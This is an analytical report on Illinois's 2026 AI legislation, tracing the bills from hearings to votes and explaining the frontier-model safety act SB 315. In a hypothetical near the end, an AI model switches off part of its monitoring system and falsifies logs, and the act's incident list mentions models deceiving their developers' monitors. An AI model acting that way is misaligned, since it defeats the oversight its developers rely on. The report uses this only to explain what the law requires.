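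Simmons's SB 3027 would have prohibited every hospital from using AI to "set or influence" prices or bills, LegiPlex reports. The concern is understandable because patients rarely know a price in advance and can't easily challenge one that an algorithm has produced. But "influence" is a broad word. Software that suggests a billing code from a doctor's notes influences the bill, and so does software that catches a double charge. The synopsis has no exception for tools that correct errors in the patient's favor. It also covers only hospitals, so an insurer could still have used AI to decide how much of a hospital bill to pay.

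Ventura's SB 2993 was about AI that prescribes medication, and Guzmán's SB 3702 was about how registered nurses use AI.

Ventura's SB 2995 would have applied to nearly every business that sells to the public. It would have barred these businesses from letting customers believe they were talking to a person when they were talking to AI. It would also have required them to offer customers a human to talk to during business hours, and to tell customers whenever they used AI to sell something. Violations would have counted as consumer fraud.

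A line at the top of a chat window would be enough to meet the first requirement. The last is much broader. Online shops use AI to recommend products, write descriptions and choose advertisements, so a notice could appear on almost every page, and customers would soon stop reading it. The right to reach a human would probably help customers the most and cost businesses the most, particularly small ones that use a chatbot because they can't afford someone to answer the phone all day.

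### Data centers

AI models are trained and run in data centers, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. A utility may have to build power lines and other equipment to supply a new data center. If regulators let the utility spread the cost across all its customers, households pay part of it. If the data center then uses less power than its owner predicted, households can end up paying for equipment that nobody needs.

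Stadelman's SB 2181, the *Illinois Data Center Energy and Water Reporting Act* (2025), would originally have required every data center in the state to report its energy and water use to the Illinois Power Agency by 31 March each year. The agency would have studied the effect on other electricity customers. Reporting was supposed to begin in January 2026, before the hearing took place. An amendment instead has the state's utility regulator study energy use and rates, with a report due by 31 March 2028. That is a long wait given how fast companies are building, and legislators could have acted sooner on the yearly figures required by the original text.

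Sen. Laura Murphy's SB 3120 would have required companies applying for the state's data center tax breaks to describe their strategy for managing water, according to ISACo's *DCEO-DATA CENTERS* (2026). The synopsis includes no limit on water use, so a company could have met the requirement with a poor strategy.

Five more bills on the agenda involved data centers, cryptocurrency mining or groundwater. Sen. Chapin Rose, a Republican, sponsored one to protect an aquifer, and Rezin sponsored one on noise from crypto mining. Crypto mining operations, like data centers, fill buildings with computers and cooling fans.

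### Schools, state agencies and the rest of the list

The table groups the 28 bills not detailed above by the subjects in their official labels. The labels come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Executive*, a list of the bills before the subcommittee's parent committee.

| Subject | Bills and sponsors |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Consumer data in general: SB 2875 (Murphy), SB 3890 (Ventura), SB 3603 (Stadelman); AI and data privacy: SB 3180 (Ventura); genetic data and neurotechnology: SB 2994 (Ventura) |
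| Social media and age checks | Reporting fraud: SB 2823 (Stadelman); pharmaceuticals: SB 3046 (Rezin); online safety: SB 3264 (Ventura); feeds: SB 3454 (Rezin); age checks for adult content: SB 3945 (Harriss); age assurance: SB 3977 (Ellman); age limits: SB 4046 (Rezin) |
| Data centers and related uses | Crypto mining noise: SB 3030 (Rezin); data centers: SB 3761 (Simmons), SB 3830 (Ventura); very large data centers: SB 4016 (Villivalam); aquifer protection: SB 4004 (Rose) |
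| Tickets | Purchasing bots: SB 3602 (Stadelman) |
| Health care | AI and prescriptions: SB 2993 (Ventura); nurses' use of AI: SB 3702 (Guzmán) |
| Schools | Technology guidance: SB 3358 (Ellman), SB 3492 (Preston); education technology and biometric data: SB 3735 (Martwick) |
| Work | AI and human rights violations: SB 3364 (Ventura); layoffs: SB 3571 (Simmons); AI in the professions: SB 3601 (Stadelman) |
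| Other | AI impact study: SB 2927 (Simmons); evidence under the marriage act: SB 3901 (Edly-Allen) |

Neurotechnology means devices that read or affect signals in the brain and nerves. Simmons's layoffs bill involved the state's WARN Act, which requires larger employers to give workers advance notice of mass layoffs.

Two of the three school bills have the same label. None of the labels refers to state agencies' own use of AI, such as software that helps decide who gets public benefits.

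Several senators had separately filed bills on the same subject. Murphy and Ventura each had a general privacy bill, Guzmán and Simmons each had a rent bill, and Simmons and Ventura each had a data center bill labeled "various". The subcommittee could therefore shorten its list considerably by merging bills before it had to reject any idea outright.

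## How the list was cut to eight bills, and what happened to the others

On 13 May 2026, about five weeks after the April hearings, Senate Democrats presented eight AI bills that they hoped to pass before the spring session ended on 31 May. The Senate passed all eight on 21 May. The House then passed a ban on ticket-buying bots and SB 315, which became the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It replaced the text of a third bill with an unrelated measure on land. The other five were still in a House committee at the end of June.

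### What senators kept from the April list

Cunningham told Schweikert that the package came partly from the hearings. It also came from private talks. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the talks and that both hired lobbyists in Springfield. Edly-Allen said that "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations led her to drop her stricter April bill and back SB 315.

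Less is known about how senators settled on the other seven bills, but comparing them with the April agenda shows roughly what they did. Seven of the eight sponsors already had a bill on that agenda on the same subject, while Sen. Karina Villa of West Chicago had none. All eight sponsors were Democrats, so the package left out all seven Republican bills, along with Cunningham's own SB 3444. On companion chatbots, senators took up Ellman's proposal, which had required the least of companies. They dropped Ventura's plan to define AI as a product and the bills on labels for AI-made media and AI in hospital billing.

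Senators did not vote these bills down. SB 3312 went back to the Assignments Committee under Rule 3-9(a), according to the Illinois General Assembly's page for the bill. Under that rule, a Senate bill that misses a deadline returns to the committee automatically.

### Why the new bills had old numbers

All eight texts went into shell bills. SB 315, for example, dates from 24 January 2025 and was still labelled "BUSINESS-TECH" when BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* recorded its progress in May 2026. Using shell bills let senators move much faster than they could have with new bills. Ellman filed the chatbot text of SB 316 on 11 May, the Executive Committee approved it on 13 May, and the full Senate passed it on 21 May.

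The single-subject rule kept senators from putting a measure on schools into "An Act concerning business", which is probably why the package's bill numbers jump from 318 to 340 and then to 415.

Senators also used shell bills for subjects other than AI. Ventura had a bill to discourage large investors from buying houses, SB 3501, and in May a bill with the same name and nearly the same content appeared as SB 331. It cleared committee on 29 May but never reached a Senate vote, according to the *Illinois End of Session Report* (2026) by the lobbying firm McGuireWoods Consulting. A shell bill saves time only in the chamber that uses it, so the AI bills still had to go through committee and three readings in the House, which had ten days left when they arrived.

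### The House working group

The House had been working on AI separately. Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch formed a working group of House Democrats early in the year to agree on an approach, and Rep. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz of Glenview led it. The House held its own subject matter hearing in early May. It also had a bill on advanced models, Didech's HB 4705, which, unlike SB 315, also covered children's safety.

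Moore links the separate talks to the chambers' separate calendars. Government Strategies' *2026 End-Of-Session Recap* (2026) also says the House and Senate shared few working days that spring, which gave members and staff less chance to negotiate.

In May, participants described those negotiations differently. Cunningham said the chambers' leaders had met that week to make a plan and that their goals were aligned. Gong-Gershowitz said her caucus was still "taking a deep dive" into the Senate's package. She wanted laws that the state could implement and enforce, and she expected intense scrutiny from the federal government and others. Both accounts could be true, but what the House did next fit hers better.

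### Chatbots: SB 316 and SB 317

Ellman's SB 316 has the same title as her April bill, which the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3384* summarizes. The main provisions are also much the same: a protocol for users who mention suicide, and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human.

The version that passed the Senate, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text, would also require companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, describing how to do it or claiming to be human. They would have to publish how many users they had referred to crisis services in the past year. If a company knew that a user was a minor, or aimed its chatbot at minors, it would have to take steps to block sexually explicit material.

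NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, partly because it said the definition of a companion was so broad that it would cover business software. The Illinois General Assembly's copy of the 11 May draft defines a companion partly as a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which could describe almost any fluent chatbot. The version that passed is much narrower. It covers only chatbots that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters, and it exempts tools that a company designs and markets mainly for business use.

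Like Ellman's April bill, the narrower definition might not cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI could argue that the program doesn't ask people about their feelings unprompted. OpenAI would have had a harder time using the exemption for business tools, because millions of people use ChatGPT for private purposes.

NetChoice also objected to the bill's enforcement provisions. The April version left enforcement to the attorney general, but SB 316 would let the state's attorney of any county bring a case, and anyone who suffered actual damages could sue under the state's consumer fraud law. NetChoice argued that having so many enforcers would make consistent compliance impossible. Illinois has 102 counties, and their prosecutors could disagree about what counts as a "reasonable" way to detect suicidal thoughts. But an individual's right to sue may be of limited use, because Illinois courts have generally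 restricted damages under the consumer fraud law to financial loss, which is not the main harm when a teenager is hurt.

Families would therefore still depend largely on tort law. SB 316 expressly preserves people's other existing claims, including product liability. NetChoice said this clause would expose companies to unlimited liability for answers nobody could foresee. That overstates its effect, because the clause creates no new claims.

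The Senate passed SB 316 unanimously, and it went to the House Executive Committee the same day.

Ventura's SB 317 would require businesses that use a customer service chatbot to tell customers at the start that they are talking to an automated system. It appears to have grown out of her SB 2995 but omits that bill's two stricter rules, on access to a human and the use of AI in selling.

A violation would count as consumer fraud, and a customer who suffered damages could sue. The right to sue was the part most likely to worry industry groups, which had asked in April that only the attorney general handle enforcement. Few such suits seem likely to succeed, because a customer would have to show a loss from not knowing that the other party was a machine. The Senate passed the bill 56 to 1, and it also went to the House Executive Committee.

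### Tickets, personal data and rents: SB 318, SB 340 and SB 343

Stadelman's SB 318, which succeeded his April ticket bill, SB 3602, bans using bots to buy more tickets than a seller allows. It also bans other ways around the limit, such as opening many accounts or getting past an online queue. The version senators saw in May would also have stopped resellers from pretending to represent an artist or venue, and required venues to disclose how many tickets they were holding back.

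The ticket-bot bill was the least controversial in the package. It has little to do with AI, because a ticket bot can be a simple program that fills in forms quickly. The bill gives Illinois its own rules to enforce, though it was arguably unnecessary because federal law has prohibited using bots to get around ticket limits since 2016. The House amended the bill and passed it unanimously on 31 May, and the Senate unanimously accepted the changes later that day. It became law on 25 June, when Pritzker signed four bills against deceptive and fraudulent business practices (Reed, 2026, *Illinois to see 4 new consumer protection laws enacted*).

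Murphy's SB 340 is a general privacy bill modeled on Minnesota's law. It succeeded her SB 2875, which an industry group had praised in April for borrowing from other states. People could tell a company to stop selling their data or using it for targeted advertising or for automated profiling that affects decisions about matters such as loans, job screening and insurance. The Illinois Senate Democrats say the bill would prohibit sales of the most sensitive data without requiring people to opt out.

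For other data, customers would have to opt out. A woman who shops online for running shoes could stop the store from selling that information, but only by finding and changing a setting. Most people never change such settings, so companies would keep much of the data they have now. That makes the bill easier for businesses to accept than Villanueva's April bill on health data, which required consent first.

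The attorney general and county state's attorneys would enforce the bill, which is closer to what the industry had asked for than private lawsuits would be. The committee still split along party lines. Eight days later the full Senate passed the bill 54 to 3, with support from nearly every Republican who voted. It then went to the House Executive Committee, which already had the chatbot bills.

Legislators instead included a 10% tax on targeted advertising in their budget package. The tax applies from January 2027 to providers that earn more than $1 million a year from such services in Illinois. Legislators did not count on any revenue from it in the current budget, because a court may strike it down.

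Guzmán's SB 343 would have changed the state's antitrust law to stop competing landlords from coordinating rents, including through shared software. Her SB 1996 and Simmons's SB 3678 had dealt with the same issue in April. A representative of Illinois REALTORS, the state's real estate association, testified that the bill put liability on landlords, who only use the software, rather than on the companies that make it.

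The objection has some force for a landlord with a few apartments, who may not know whether a program's advice draws on competitors' private data. It has less force for a large property company, which can ask the vendor before signing a contract. Landlords also collect the higher rent, so a law that punished only software companies would leave them a reason to look for another way to coordinate.

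The rent ban was the most divisive bill in the package, and it passed the Senate by only 34 to 21. Republicans hold 19 of the 59 seats, so at least two Democrats must have voted against it. On 28 May, a House amendment replaced the whole text with a measure giving Cook County and Calumet City "quick-take" power over certain land for economic development. This power lets them take possession before a court has settled what to pay the owner. Because the Senate had already passed the bill, reusing it was a quick way to pass something else. The amended bill went to the governor without the rent ban, which went no further.

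### Schools: SB 415 and SB 416

In April, Martwick's SB 3735 covered both education technology and biometric data. In May these became separate bills, and Villa sponsored the one on biometrics. She said students in her district had worried about schools capturing their biometric data.

In May, Schweikert described SB 415 as a restriction on facial recognition in school cameras. Sen. John Curran of Downers Grove, the Republican leader, objected that it could make schools less safe. He argued that the software would improve and that he would put students' security ahead of a visitor's privacy. Villa promised an amendment to explain how schools should treat existing contracts and data, and whether the bill covered teachers and visitors as well as students. The Republicans on the committee voted for the bill anyway, and the full Senate passed it unanimously.

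The bill may not have settled Curran's question. According to McGuireWoods Consulting, it limits biometric systems to legitimate instructional purposes, as each district defines them, and to identification or fraud prevention. A camera that recognizes a banned visitor at the door is used for identification, not teaching. Its legality under the bill would depend largely on whether a district has to meet both conditions and how freely it can define instructional purposes.

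Martwick's SB 416 would bar teachers from using AI to grade work that requires professional judgment. A machine could presumably still score a multiple-choice test, but a teacher could not have a chatbot grade essays. School boards would have to approve any AI model that schools use and send schools a list of approved models at the start of each year.

Martwick argued that AI systems have implicit biases, which is a fair concern, but he didn't compare them with teachers' biases. His other argument, that education should be a collaboration between human beings, doesn't depend on which grader is more accurate. Press accounts of the committee hearing include no objections, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously. The bill was in the House Executive Committee when the 2026–27 school year, its original deadline for school boards, began.

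### The House's bills on prices, children and data centers

HB 4248, from Rep. Maura Hirschauer of Batavia, would ban surveillance pricing. It incorporated the proposal Peters presented in April but left out the private right to sue, which had worried businesses. According to McGuireWoods Consulting, the attorney general would investigate and bring cases, and companies could still use personal data to judge creditworthiness. Hirschauer argued that shoppers cannot compare prices fairly if prices change based on hidden surveillance of their behavior.

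The House passed the proposed ban by 78 to 19 on 22 May. The Senate amended it and passed it by 41 to 16 on 31 May, the last scheduled day. The House then had to vote on whether to concur with the Senate's version, but it adjourned without doing so, according to *Glock ban, prescription drug board among measures that stall in final days* (Szalinski, Hytrek and Schweikert, 2026).

HB 5511, the Children's Online Safety Act, which Gong-Gershowitz herself sponsored, did pass. It requires makers of phones and operating systems to establish a user's age category and send it to certain online platforms. If the category indicates a minor, the platform must apply protective settings by default. It may not send notifications between 10 pm and 7 am, and social media platforms that the bill classes as addictive may not autoplay videos. Parents get some control over the settings.

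The design reduces one of the problems with age checks that the industry had raised in April, because a platform could learn that a user is under 18 without asking for an ID itself. The privacy risk moves to the company behind the phone's software, which would have to check the user's age instead. The bill sets rules to protect the data used in the check.

The House passed HB 5511 by 82 to 27 on 16 April. On 1 June, the Senate unanimously approved an amended version and the House unanimously accepted the amendments. Pritzker had not acted on it by 29 June, and after that only a veto could have stopped it.

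HB 5513, the POWER Act, was the most ambitious data center bill. Its Senate version, Villivalam's SB 4016, was on the April agenda. The bill would have required data centers to supply and pay for their own renewable energy, report their water use and sign agreements on benefits for nearby communities. Beecher Local's *Questions loom after data center legislation stalls* (2026) adds that it would have barred them from shifting costs onto other customers or signing nondisclosure agreements with local governments.

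Labor unions and the data center industry warned that strict rules might drive developers to other states, which would cost communities tax revenue. Their warning is hard to test because Illinois was also offering data centers tax incentives. A developer might accept tougher rules to keep the incentives, but leave if the state tightened the rules and withdrew the incentives at the same time. In late May, the bill's sponsors conceded that it would not pass that spring and called for a pause in the tax credits, Capitol News Illinois reported. The legislature didn't agree to the pause either.

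Pritzker then ordered a pause himself. In February he had asked legislators to raise electricity rates for data centers, which he said were "asking just too much for too little in return", according to Fortune (2026).

### Votes and outcomes

The table gives the votes and each bill's status on 29 June, unless it shows a later date. It includes SB 315 for comparison.

| Bill | Subject | Senate | House | Outcome |
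|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | Safety of advanced models | 52–5, 21 May | Unanimous, 27 May | Signed 6 July |
| SB 316 | Companion chatbots | Unanimous, 21 May | No vote | In House Executive Committee |
| SB 317 | Customer service chatbots | 56–1, 21 May | No vote | In House Executive Committee |
| SB 318 | Ticket bots | Unanimous, 21 May; concurred 31 May | Unanimous, 31 May | Signed 25 June |
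| SB 340 | Data privacy | 54–3, 21 May | No vote | In House Executive Committee |
| SB 343 | Rent-setting software | 34–21, 21 May | No vote on the rent text | Became a land measure |
| SB 415 | Biometrics in schools | Unanimous, 21 May | No vote | In House Executive Committee |
| SB 416 | AI grading | Unanimous, 21 May | No vote | In House Executive Committee |
| HB 4248 | Surveillance pricing | 41–16, 31 May | 78–19, 22 May | No concurrence vote in the House |
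| HB 5511 | Children's online safety | Unanimous, 1 June | 82–27, 16 April; concurred 1 June | Sent to the governor |
| HB 5513 | Data centers | No vote | No vote | Talks stalled in December |

### Why some passed and others did not

Senate support does not explain which bills stalled in the House. The five that stalled in the House Executive Committee had drawn only four "no" votes between them in the Senate, while SB 315 drew five and still passed the House within a week. The stalled bills also had House sponsors. Gong-Gershowitz, the leader of the working group, sponsored both chatbot bills in the House.

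Lack of time explains more of the outcome. HB 5511 reached the Senate in mid-April, which left six weeks for negotiation. But the Senate's bills reached the House ten days before the scheduled end of the session, in which legislators also had to pass a budget. Government Strategies says several major debates stayed unresolved until the final hours because the two chambers' calendars overlapped so little. The clearest example is HB 4248, whose amended text reached the House on the last scheduled day.

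But ten days was enough to pass SB 315 and SB 318, so the House was also choosing which bills to pass. SB 315 had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic after months of talks, and SB 318 had no visible opponents, while an organized industry group opposed SB 316. The House may have passed the bills that were already settled and put off those that needed more work, as Gong-Gershowitz's remarks in May suggested it might. That explanation fits SB 416 less well, since it had no obvious opponents either. Neither Gong-Gershowitz nor Welch appears to have explained publicly why particular bills did not get a vote.

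Capitol News Illinois reported on 17 June that the two sides had held no formal negotiations on data centers during the session.

### The veto session and January

Legislators scheduled the autumn veto session for 17–19 November and 1–3 December. Pritzker said in October that he expected a data center bill to be ready for it. The House majority leader thought early January was more likely, according to Talamonti (2026), in *House leader ‘hoping’ to pass data center bill in January*.

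Supporters of the POWER Act rallied in Springfield on 18 November. By 2 December, Villivalam was sponsoring both that act and a second data center bill, which environmental advocates called "skinny". Dougherty (2026), in *Data center inaction*, reported that negotiations had broken down by that date but were due to continue after the session. Villivalam's sponsorship of both bills suggests that he was looking for a smaller one that could pass, though the advocates' name for it suggests that they were not ready to settle for it. Gopal (2026), in *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*, described January as the last chance to pass the POWER Act.

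It is unclear whether the House considered any of the five stalled Senate bills, or HB 4248, in November or December. It could still have taken them up then, despite their failure in the spring. Plans for a Chicago Bears stadium and a downtown Springfield hotel had also stalled in the House around the end of the spring session, and legislators approved versions of both in the first days of December, according to *Isabel's morning briefing* (Miller, 2026).

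Government Strategies thought a January sitting very likely. Legislators call it a lame duck session, because outgoing members can still vote until the new General Assembly takes over on 13 January 2027. Passing a bill that takes effect immediately is easier then than in the veto session. It takes 60 votes in the House in January, compared with 71 in December, because the rule that delays late bills applies only to those passed after 31 May.

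If the House has not yet voted on the Senate's changes to HB 4248, a single vote to accept them would send the bill to the governor. Any of the five Senate bills still in committee would need a committee vote and two more readings. The ban on coordinated rents would need a new bill, because SB 343 now contains the land measure.

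## The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, was the only bill in the Senate's May package about catastrophic harm from frontier models. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage that risk, report dangerous incidents to the state, and pay an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own rules. California and New York already had similar laws, but neither required a yearly audit.

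### What Edly-Allen gave up

The audit requirement was first proposed before the 2026 bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which Rep. Daniel Didech of Buffalo Grove proposed that February, would have required an audit and made developers publish a risk assessment every 90 days. His 2026 bill, HB 4705, kept the audit and added duties for chatbot companies. Edly-Allen sponsored the Senate version, SB 3261, until she switched to SB 315.

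The largest loss was HB 4705's protections for children, none of which are in SB 315. HB 4705 would have required a company to plan for the risk that its chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, coming from a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress. The company would also have had to publish a summary of its assessments before putting a new model into the chatbot, and report a child's death or injury within 15 days. A case in which a chatbot encourages one teenager to self-harm falls far below SB 315's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the act does little for families like those suing OpenAI, though it leaves their existing rights intact.

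Edly-Allen also dropped the ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. SB 315, like her milder April bill, SB 3312, only requires a developer to describe how it approaches such risks and then follow that description. The bill no longer lets the attorney general update its definitions as technology changes. It also no longer requires developers to explain how they manage the risk of using their own models for AI research, which HB 4705 had listed separately.

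SB 315 is stricter than HB 4705 in other respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and fines for repeat violations are three times as high. The public will also see a version of each audit report, whereas HB 4705 only required the company to keep the report and let the attorney general inspect it.

Edly-Allen attributed her change to "red lines" in the negotiations, but Moore doesn't say who set them. Anthropic probably did not set the one on child protection, since it had supported HB 4705.

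### Ten days of amendments

Edly-Allen filed the first full text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), on 11 May. It would have started the audits on 1 January 2027, and its only rule for how auditors should work was to follow "best practices". In committee two days later, Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained that nothing would stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to Schweikert's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

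He had a point, and a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, addressed it. An auditor must now show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. The amendment also delayed the audits by a year and required large developers to register with the state and pay fees. Schweikert reports that that week's amendments responded to requests from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

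Some of the new wording helped developers. The first version required auditors to list any noncompliance they found. The second required them to state whether the company had "substantially complied" and to describe "material deviations", so they could overlook small failures. The first version also let the attorney general read the audit report with only the redactions that federal law required. Under the final act, a developer can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the state's copy. The attorney general, who enforces the law, may therefore see less than the auditor did, but could presumably demand more in a lawsuit.

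The last *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) came on 21 May, the day of the Senate vote. It deleted two sentences about companies that modify another company's model. Those sentences had said that the original developer was not responsible, as a frontier developer, for the modified version, and that the modifying company counted as a frontier developer only if it met the definition itself. Without them, the position is less clear. The act counts the computing used for the original training as well as for later changes, so a start-up that makes small adjustments to a huge open model could arguably be a frontier developer, though as a small company it would have only the lighter duties.

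The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 the same day, and all five opponents were Republicans. On 25 May, House members voted 66 to 29 to suspend the rule on advance notice of committee hearings, according to LegiScan. The House Executive Committee approved the bill 12 to 0 the next day, and the full House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. The House made no changes, so the Senate did not need a concurrence vote. Didech briefly held the bill back with a motion to reconsider, which he withdrew on 29 May. By then Curran and Tony McCombie, the House Republican leader, had signed on as co-sponsors.

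The bill reached Pritzker on 26 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and he signed it on 6 July. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, dates the signing to 7 July, but Dougherty of Capitol News Illinois reported from the ceremony on 6 July.

### Who the law covers

The enacted text applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a technology giant therefore counts as large. An independent laboratory with no product to sell does not, even if it has raised billions of dollars from investors.

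The act keeps the definition of catastrophic risk from Edly-Allen's April bills. That definition covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime on its own, or escapes control. The act excludes risk from information available in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook, and does not count a fall in share prices as damage.

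The definition is narrow. At the signing, Didech said the dangers were not theoretical and mentioned a mass shooting inspired by AI and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. A shooting with ordinary guns would fall outside the definition, even if a chatbot had encouraged the shooter. The attack on the utility would qualify only if the model had acted largely by itself and the potential harm was large enough.

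### What developers must do

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. The act sets no minimum standard for tests or safeguards.

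Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer only has to list the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions, along with a website and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include all this in the system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model.

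Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. An incident can be:

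- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights;
- a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen without harm to anyone. The act took this list from SB 3312, so it has the same gap. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July would not by itself require a report.

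Large developers must also send the agency a confidential summary of risks from their internal use of frontier models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

The whistleblower rules mainly protect employees who assess or manage the risk of these incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the state, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. A separate amendment to the state's Whistleblower Act protects any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith.

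A drafting error in the act could worry such employees. The act exempts their reports from public records requests but refers to reports "made under Section 30", which has nothing to do with whistleblowers, instead of Section 20, which contains their protections. A court might well treat this as an obvious mistake, but employees would prefer not to rely on that when deciding whether to report an employer.

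### Registration, fines and local rules

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must include the developer's business names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has owned that much in the past five years. Large developers share the state's cost of administering the law.

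For most violations, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. The emergency management agency can also fine a company $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for failing to register or for leaving false information uncorrected, so press reports that give the attorney general exclusive enforcement power are only partly right. The act provides no fine for a smaller developer that fails to report an incident.

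People cannot sue a developer for violating the act, but they keep their rights under other laws. A disaster victim could still sue for negligence, for example. SB 3444, the bill OpenAI originally supported, would often have prevented such lawsuits.

The act also stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models. This is narrower than the preemption of local AI regulation that Davis Wright Tremaine describes. Chicago could not write its own safety law for frontier models, but the act would not stop it from regulating the software that a landlord uses to set rents.

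A developer can instead comply by following a federal standard that the agency has designated. The first draft let a federal standard replace only the rules on incident reports, while the final act lets it replace all the requirements, but only if it requires equivalent outside audits. Following a standard without such audits would therefore not exempt a developer from the Illinois audit, though Congress could still override the state law directly.

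### When each duty begins

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and legislators postponed only two duties. In a report of the signing, Dougherty wrongly gave the effective date as 1 January 2028. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, also wrote that legislators had moved the effective date to 2028.

| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | 1 January 2027 |
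| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers and tell them their rights | All frontier developers; large ones add an anonymous channel | 1 January 2027 |
| Register and pay fees | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
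| Publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later |

Throughout 2027, a large developer must summarize the risk assessments it has made under its framework, although Illinois does not yet require it to have one. Most large developers will have one anyway, because of the California and New York laws.

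### Two developers, one incident

Suppose Prairie AI earns $600 million a year and Wabash AI earns $300 million. Neither has affiliates. Each trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and releases it on 1 March 2027.

Prairie must register and pay its fee by 1 January 2027, two months before the release. It must also have an anonymous channel for employees by then, and start sending summaries to the state about the risks from using its models internally. On 1 March it publishes a transparency report that includes its risk assessments. Wabash publishes only the basic facts about its model. It doesn't have to register, pay fees or send summaries, but it must protect and inform the employees who work on these risks.

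One Monday in June, engineers at each company discover that the model, while doing ordinary programming work, has switched off part of the monitoring system and falsified the logs to hide it. By 9 am they have enough evidence to believe that the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both companies have until 9 am on Thursday to report it to the agency and the attorney general. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. If engineers also discover at 9 am that the model can operate valves at a chemical plant and people could die at any moment, the company has until 9 am on Tuesday to alert a suitable authority.

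If neither company reports the incident, Prairie risks a fine of up to $1 million, about 0.17% of its yearly revenue. A later violation could cost it $3 million. Wabash would have broken the same rule but would face no fine under the act.

The act doesn't require either company to fix the model or take it offline. The public may not hear about the incident, because the reports are exempt from public records requests, though the state can pass them to the governor, legislators or the federal government. Otherwise, the incident may first appear, without the company's name, in the agency's first annual report, which is due by 1 January 2029, about 18 months later.

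From 1 January 2028, Prairie must also publish its framework and hire an auditor. If Prairie commits in the framework to suspending any model that deceives its monitors but keeps such a model running, the attorney general can fine it for breaking its own rule. The auditor has no fixed deadline, but Prairie must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

None of these requirements apply to Wabash until it grows. If it earns $520 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029. Its framework is due immediately, and the audit requirement takes effect 90 days later, on 1 April.

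### How the law compares with California's and New York's

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After first passing the RAISE Act, New York legislators amended it with S.8828, which brought it much closer to California's law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a "core regulatory template" that California, New York and Illinois share.

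| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
| Published framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
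| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

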